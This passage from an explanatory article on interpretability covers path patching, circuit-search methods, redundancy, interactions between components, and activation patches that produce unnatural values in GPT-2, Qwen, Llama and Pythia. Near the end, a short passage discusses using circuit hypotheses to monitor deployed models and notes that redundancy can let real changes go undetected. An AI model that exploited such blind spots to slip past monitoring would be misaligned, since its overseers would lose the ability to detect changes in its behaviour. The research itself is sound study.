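On the benchmark's Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, IPE is among the best methods, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. Removing paths instead of giving them counterfactual values produced much weaker scores, with a CMD of 0.28 and a CPR of 0.72. On Qwen-2.5, the counterfactual version scored not far from random edges, with a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35. Its CMD on multiple-choice questions in the same model was 0.54. Brunello and colleagues suggest that IPE finds few new edges because its paths often reuse the same ones.

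### Why path scores and edge scores differ

An edge patch changes every path that uses the edge. Suppose a head sends a signal to an MLP layer, and the MLP layer's output raises the logit difference by 3 directly and lowers it by 3 through a later head. Patching the edge from the first head to the MLP layer doesn't change the logit difference, because the two effects cancel. IPE gives the two paths scores of equal size and opposite sign.

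Path scores also don't add up to edge scores when later functions are nonlinear. In the two-layer network, patching the two paths through f1 separately changes the output by 7 and 16, but patching the edge they share, f1 → output, changes it by 27.

The benchmark accepts only nodes and edges, so Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by summing the scores of all the paths that contain it. An edge on many weak paths can therefore rank above one on a single strong path. The selected edges also allow any other path that uses only those edges, even if IPE gave that path a low score. Because the benchmark evaluates this converted result, IPE's poor score on Qwen-2.5 doesn't show how well the paths it discovered would do as a path hypothesis.

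### Tracing decisions in reasoning models

Researchers also trace connections between heads in larger models. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* studies how five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and phi-4) apply logical rules. The prompt gives facts and rules, and the model writes out its reasoning step by step. The models were least certain at the tokens where they chose a premise, decided whether to stop adding premises, or chose a rule.

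For each decision, the researchers first restored one head at a time in a counterfactual run and ranked the heads by how much of the original behaviour returned. They then used total-effect path patching on pairs of high-ranking heads. In a reference run, they replaced the earlier head's output with its counterfactual output, recomputed everything after it, and recorded the later head's new output. They put only this new output into a second reference run and measured the change in the final logits.

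Because no other heads were frozen, the score for heads A and C can be high even if A affects C only through head B. The score also favours receivers that strongly influence the output, because a change in a weak receiver can't have much effect, however strongly the sender controls it.

About 3% of heads were enough for each decision (30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Across the models, restoring such a set on newly generated problems recovered nearly all of the logit difference for selecting premises and rules, and roughly 60–85% for deciding when to stop. Earlier heads that read the facts and rules mostly had weaker effects, presumably because several of them carry the same information.

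When the researchers zeroed the leading heads for all three decisions, about 3% of all heads, the models got almost no reasoning steps right on the artificial problems. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Performance also collapsed on two existing logic benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less but still noticeably, so the heads aren't used only for logic. Some of the damage may also come from the zeros themselves.

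These experiments support the choice of heads more than the connections between them. To test the connections, the researchers would have to give counterfactual values to every route between the heads except the ones in their diagram.

### Testing the final set

Tracing by hand, ranking heads, EAP, IPE and total-effect patching all score parts of the network separately, so their scores don't show what happens when many paths change together. For instance, if either of two paths is enough to produce a behaviour, each can score zero even though leaving out both destroys the behaviour. The set of paths found by any of these methods therefore needs to be tested as a whole, with every path outside the set receiving x_c.

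ACDC measures the whole set of edges it has kept throughout the search. With KL divergence, it tracks the average unexplained effect of that set. Edge pruning also evaluates many edges together. But both methods choose edges that do well on the examples used in the search, so the final set still needs to be tested on new pairs.

The test should also match the kind of hypothesis. Edge patches can test a set of edges, but testing the paths that IPE finds requires a patched run in which only those paths receive x_r. The test can use a different error measure from the search. For example, EAP can't use KL divergence to find edges, but a researcher can use KL divergence to test them, because the test runs the patch instead of estimating its effect.

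## What a small unexplained effect does and does not show

A small average unexplained effect shows that the paths in P are enough to reproduce the network's output on the tested pairs. It doesn't show that P contains every path the network uses, or that no other set of paths would reproduce the output equally well.

### Enough paths, or all of them

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the difference between sufficiency and completeness with a majority vote. Suppose five identical components each output +1 or −1, and the network outputs whichever value is more common. All five components output +1 on x_r and −1 on x_c. If P contains the paths through three of the components, the patched run has three outputs of +1 and two of −1. The network's output doesn't change, so the AUE is zero, although P leaves out two fifths of the mechanism. All 16 sets of three or more components score 100%,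 and every smaller set scores 0%.

Something similar can happen when several correlated rules of thumb feed into a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. Suppose each of five rules adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer on x_r and subtracts 2 on x_c. On x_r, the full network has log-odds of 10, a probability of 99.995%. If P leaves out one rule, the log-odds fall to 6, but the probability is still 99.75%. The hypothesis explains 99.8% of the effect on the probability but only 80% of the effect on the log-odds. Measuring the output before it levels off can therefore expose an omission, though this doesn't help if the function is deep inside the network.

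The backup name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit are a real example of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found them only after disabling the main name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such heads to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. They say backups usually compensate only in part, and cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

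Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each backup head matters before and after disabling the name movers. Giving head 10.2 its counterfactual output lowered the logit difference by 0.05 before and 0.31 after. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02, so these three seem to work alongside the name movers all the time, even though they are also labelled "backup" heads.

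A hypothesis can leave out a head like 10.2 with little increase in its AUE, because the head contributes little while the name movers work normally. Such a hypothesis may describe the normal computation well, but it would mislead someone who wanted to stop the behaviour by disabling the name movers.

Knocking out the proposed set as well, by feeding x_c to the paths in P and x_r to all the others, can reveal paths that the hypothesis missed. If the behaviour remains, something outside P can produce it. For example, a hypothesis that includes only one input to an OR gate has an AUE of zero, but knocking out that input changes nothing, which shows that the other input also matters.

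The majority vote passes even this test. When three of the five voters receive x_c, the answer changes, just as it would if they were the whole mechanism. To detect the other two, the researcher can remove one of the three from both P and the full network. P then has only two voters with reference values and gives the wrong answer, while the full network has four and still gives the right one. A complete check would compare P with the full network after removing each subset of P from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice the researcher has to pick groups that seem likely to have substitutes, such as all heads with the same role.

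### When effects depend on each other

Researchers often build P from scores for single components. These scores can mislead because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is carrying. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this dependence with four runs. Let Y(rest, component) be the output, such as the logit difference, with r for reference values and c for counterfactual ones:

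Noising effect = Y(r, r) − Y(r, c)

Pure indirect effect = Y(c, r) − Y(c, c)

Interaction = Y(r, r) − Y(r, c) − Y(c, r) + Y(c, c)

The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures. It is "pure" in the sense that only the component carries the reference input, so nothing that bypasses the component can contribute. Adding the interaction to it gives the noising effect. (The two effects of 20 and 16 for one path in the two-layer network differed for the same reason.)

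Head 9.9, a name mover, shows how large the interaction can be. Its pure indirect effect on the logit difference is 2.575, the highest of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Its interaction is −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294, the twelfth highest. The head contributes much less when the rest of the network also runs on the reference prompt.

The heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. When the counterfactual prompt has three different names, restoring one of these heads has almost no effect, because the prompt contains no repetition for the rest of the mechanism to use. Nearly all of their effect is interaction. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising.

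Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far changing the input moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. This explains why the noising and denoising rankings compared earlier were almost identical for subject-verb agreement prompts that differ in one word, but not for the Mary-and-John task when the counterfactual used three unrelated names. When the counterfactual only swapped the two original names, the correlation between the rankings in GPT-2 small rose from 0.51 to 0.919.

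Near-identical prompts make the rankings more stable, but they can hide part of the mechanism. When the counterfactual swaps the names, ranking heads by noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the counterfactual has three different names.

Tests on compiled transformers may also make a search method look more reliable than it is. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs the researchers tested, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A method that scores parts separately can do well on such networks and still fail on a trained one.

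Interactions also arise between groups of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small with counterfactual values, on 1,000 pairs of prompts:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.68 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |

Replacing every head does less damage than replacing only the circuit, and this was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The separate effects of the two groups add up to 6.19, about 2.5 more than their joint effect. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the preference for the right name when the circuit is intact, but they shift the output toward the wrong name when the circuit is replaced, so replacing them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

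The 1.44 in the last row is a signed version of the AUE, for the hypothesis that only the circuit's heads matter. Scores for single heads can't predict it, because the effect of replacing 118 heads together also includes an interaction for every group of two or more heads, including 6,903 pairs. The same applies to scores for single paths. The AUE is still a valid measure of the whole set, because the patched run includes all these interactions.

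*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) shows in a short derivation that separate scores have the same limitation for edges that enter the same component. The researchers trained a neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, using information about how the edges connect. Its median score on 16 unseen cases was 0.946 with this information and 0.926 without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The gain is small and was measured on artificial models with known circuits, so it is only weak evidence that modelling the relationships between edges helps.

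Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should use interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove them. An interaction near zero means that noising and denoising give a component nearly the same score, so researchers can rely on that score more. A large interaction is a warning that the component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components, and the sign of the interaction gives a clue about how. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have negative interactions and the heads that detect the repetition have positive ones. Measuring interactions takes little compute because two of the four runs are the same for every component.

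Different relationships between components can produce interactions with the same sign. The negative name movers also have positive interactions, but in their case this is because much of the harm they do depends on the S-inhibition heads. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the harm from head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. The researchers could interpret these values because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. In a less familiar network, the interactions are more useful for choosing which groups to knock out together than for explaining what the components do.

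### Paths that cancel

Paths that cancel on the chosen inputs count as unimportant, but they may not cancel on other inputs. Suppose the layer in the earlier example, which outputs −x and so cancels the skip connection around it, can only output values between −3 and 3. The two paths still cancel when x is 2, but when x is 10 they add up to 10 − 3 = 7. A researcher who tests only inputs between −3 and 3 can leave out both paths without any error. With x_r = 10 and x_c = 0, leaving them out gives an error of 7.

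Leaving out the two paths is a fair simplification if they cancel on every tested input and the claim covers only those inputs. Errors that cancel only when averaged over different prompts are a separate problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that a layer might learn to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful to the prediction. An explanation of the prediction doesn't need to include information that the network adds and then erases.

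The simplification is no longer fair for predicting what the network will do on other inputs or after one of the paths is changed. Deleting the layer in the example would let x through to the output, although the layer was unimportant under the hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to training, where a low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a low loss elsewhere, and more varied data may help for the same reason.

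### Values that no input would produce

Mixing signals from x_r and x_c can activate a route that the network never uses on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a small example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A network turns its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third value.

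Suppose a researcher patches only the direction in which the first two hidden values rise together. The patch changes both values by the same amount, so that their sum matches the sum on the other input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had transferred the signal. But the first value never affects the output, so the patch acts through the second value, which is zero on every real input and normally contributes nothing.

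Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for which position to avoid. Layer 8's MLP lies between the two groups but plays little part in the known circuit. Using distributed alignment search, the method described earlier that optimises a rotation, they found a single direction in this MLP's neurons that seemed to carry the position. They found another in the residual stream after the layer, where the signal does pass. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong name. At 100% the two names score equally on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher.

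| Patched | Reduction | Reduction without the part that can't affect later layers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in it removed nearly half of the preference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard. The layer compresses 3,072 neuron values into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output.

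Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for this. They apply the same test to the small network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that the output weights discard leaves only 20% of its effect and the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly labels the true route an illusion. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters, because several components usually contribute to one signal and three shifts of this size would reliably change the answer.

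The reply shows that the test is unreliable as a definition of an illusion, but it is less convincing about the MLP layer. Patching in the whole layer's natural values from the other prompt does not move the answer in the expected direction, while patching in an unnatural combination of values from the two prompts does. This comparison doesn't depend on the disputed test, and it suggests that the patch created much of the effect it appeared to locate.

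Grant and colleagues found that three other kinds of intervention produced unnatural activations: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions (which describe each activation as a sum of a few learned features), and distributed alignment search. The altered activations all differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't invalidate a result. But an unusual activation can switch on a hidden route, or it can leave the measured output unchanged and still change the network's behaviour in other circumstances. Whether the unusual activation is harmful therefore depends on what the researcher claims.

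In a language model with 7 billion parameters, researchers added a penalty for unnatural activations to the search for a direction. This kept the activations closer to normal without lowering the method's accuracy.

None of these experiments patched complete paths, so they don't show how often the problem affects an AUE. Path patching has some protection against it because it copies values that the network computed instead of optimising a direction until the output changes. A researcher who searches through thousands of hypotheses for the lowest AUE loses some of that protection. Unnatural mixtures can also raise the AUE by disrupting a component, which makes a good hypothesis fail, or lower it by activating a dormant route, which lets a bad one pass.

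The risk depends on where signals from the two inputs mix. If P consists of every path that ends in one of the three name movers, each name mover runs entirely on x_r, and the signals mix only in the final residual stream. Under the induction hypotheses, they mix inside a head's queries, keys and values, where there are more ways for strange behaviour to arise. It helps to check whether the attention patterns of components with mixed inputs resemble those on ordinary text, and whether the result holds when the two prompts are more alike.

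### Other sets that score just as well

In the majority vote, every group of three voters passes both the AUE test and the knockout test. The copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that real networks can be similar. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of four token-frequency ranges and a mixed-frequency control, in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

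In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, while circuits for different ranges shared 36.6%. Only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three repeated searches. Yet a circuit tested on the data from another search for the same range kept 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy, depending on the model. Knocking out a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. So a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it can destroy that behaviour, without it being the only such circuit.

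The researchers also tested whether the edges found for only one range help specifically with tokens in that range. They added these edges to those shared by all the circuits. The improvement on the other ranges was 81–97% as large as on the range the edges came from, so the edges seem to help with copying in general.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits found on common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. The study also treated all token positions alike, so the circuits may differ in which positions they use.

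Keeping all of a component's outgoing connections can hide this variety, and Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against it. In the largest model, keeping them all raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Allowing so many extra routes makes different hypotheses look equally good.

According to Tan and colleagues, there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. A low AUE therefore supports the claim that a set of paths is sufficient, but claiming that these are *the* paths also requires repeated searches.

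A set can also do well because it contains parts that the network needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the Mary-and-John task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half the examples. They compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) with circuits made of single MLP neurons.

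They measured consistency by how much of an example's own circuit belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. These are the results with EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier:

| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
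| Extra accuracy lost by zeroing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent across examples of the same task, but zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but circuits for different examples of the same task shared few neurons. A second search method gave the same contrast, as did replacing values with means instead of zeros.

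The circuit found also depended heavily on the search method. The two methods' component circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their parts on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These layers probably do work that many tasks depend on.

Li and Subramani removed components and measured the lost accuracy, whereas path patching can compare closely matched prompts. This comparison leaves out general components that do the same thing on both prompts, but it does not leave out a layer that processes names in one task and numbers in another. The AUE on a single task therefore doesn't show whether a set of paths is specific to a behaviour. To find out, the researcher also has to knock out those paths on unrelated tasks.

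An explanation can be sound even if the parts it identifies are also used for other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop reusable parts because this helps them generalise. If so, an explanation with a low AUE can accurately describe how the network performs a task, but the low AUE isn't evidence that the network has a separate mechanism for that task.

### Whether a low score is useful

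Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped that path patching would produce useful simplified descriptions of networks, but did not test whether a lower AUE makes a description more useful. They expect the AUE to predict usefulness only partly. They compare the AUE to a language model's training loss, which is related to performance on later tasks but leaves out other influences, such as the model's shape.

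One proposed use is finding adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Someone who knew which rules of thumb a model relies on could look for inputs on which those rules give the wrong answer. This could also test the AUE. Researchers could design difficult inputs from each of several hypotheses with different scores, then see whether the better-scoring hypotheses lead to more failures.

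"Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" suggests using a hypothesis to monitor a model after release. If a set of paths explained a behaviour throughout training but stops explaining it in use, the model may be producing the same output for a different reason, which would be worth investigating. The average unexplained effect (AUE) would have to be consistently low on normal inputs, or there would be too many false alarms. Redundancy in the model could also cause real changes to be missed. In a majority vote among five voters, for example, two could change completely without affecting the score of a hypothesis based on the other three.

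Model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a fact or behaviour, tests more directly whether localisation is useful, and the results are discouraging. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit. Such an edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact, so its success is poor evidence that the localisation was right. Makelov and colleagues offer dormant pathways as an explanation for other researchers' earlier finding that edits can work whether or not the edited weights store the fact.

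Even if a localisation is accurate, an edit based on it may still have side effects. Li and Subramani point out that if many tasks depend on the same MLP layer, changing its weights to correct one fact may damage performance on the other tasks. Someone who plans to edit a model because of a low AUE therefore also needs to measure how the edit affects unrelated behaviour.
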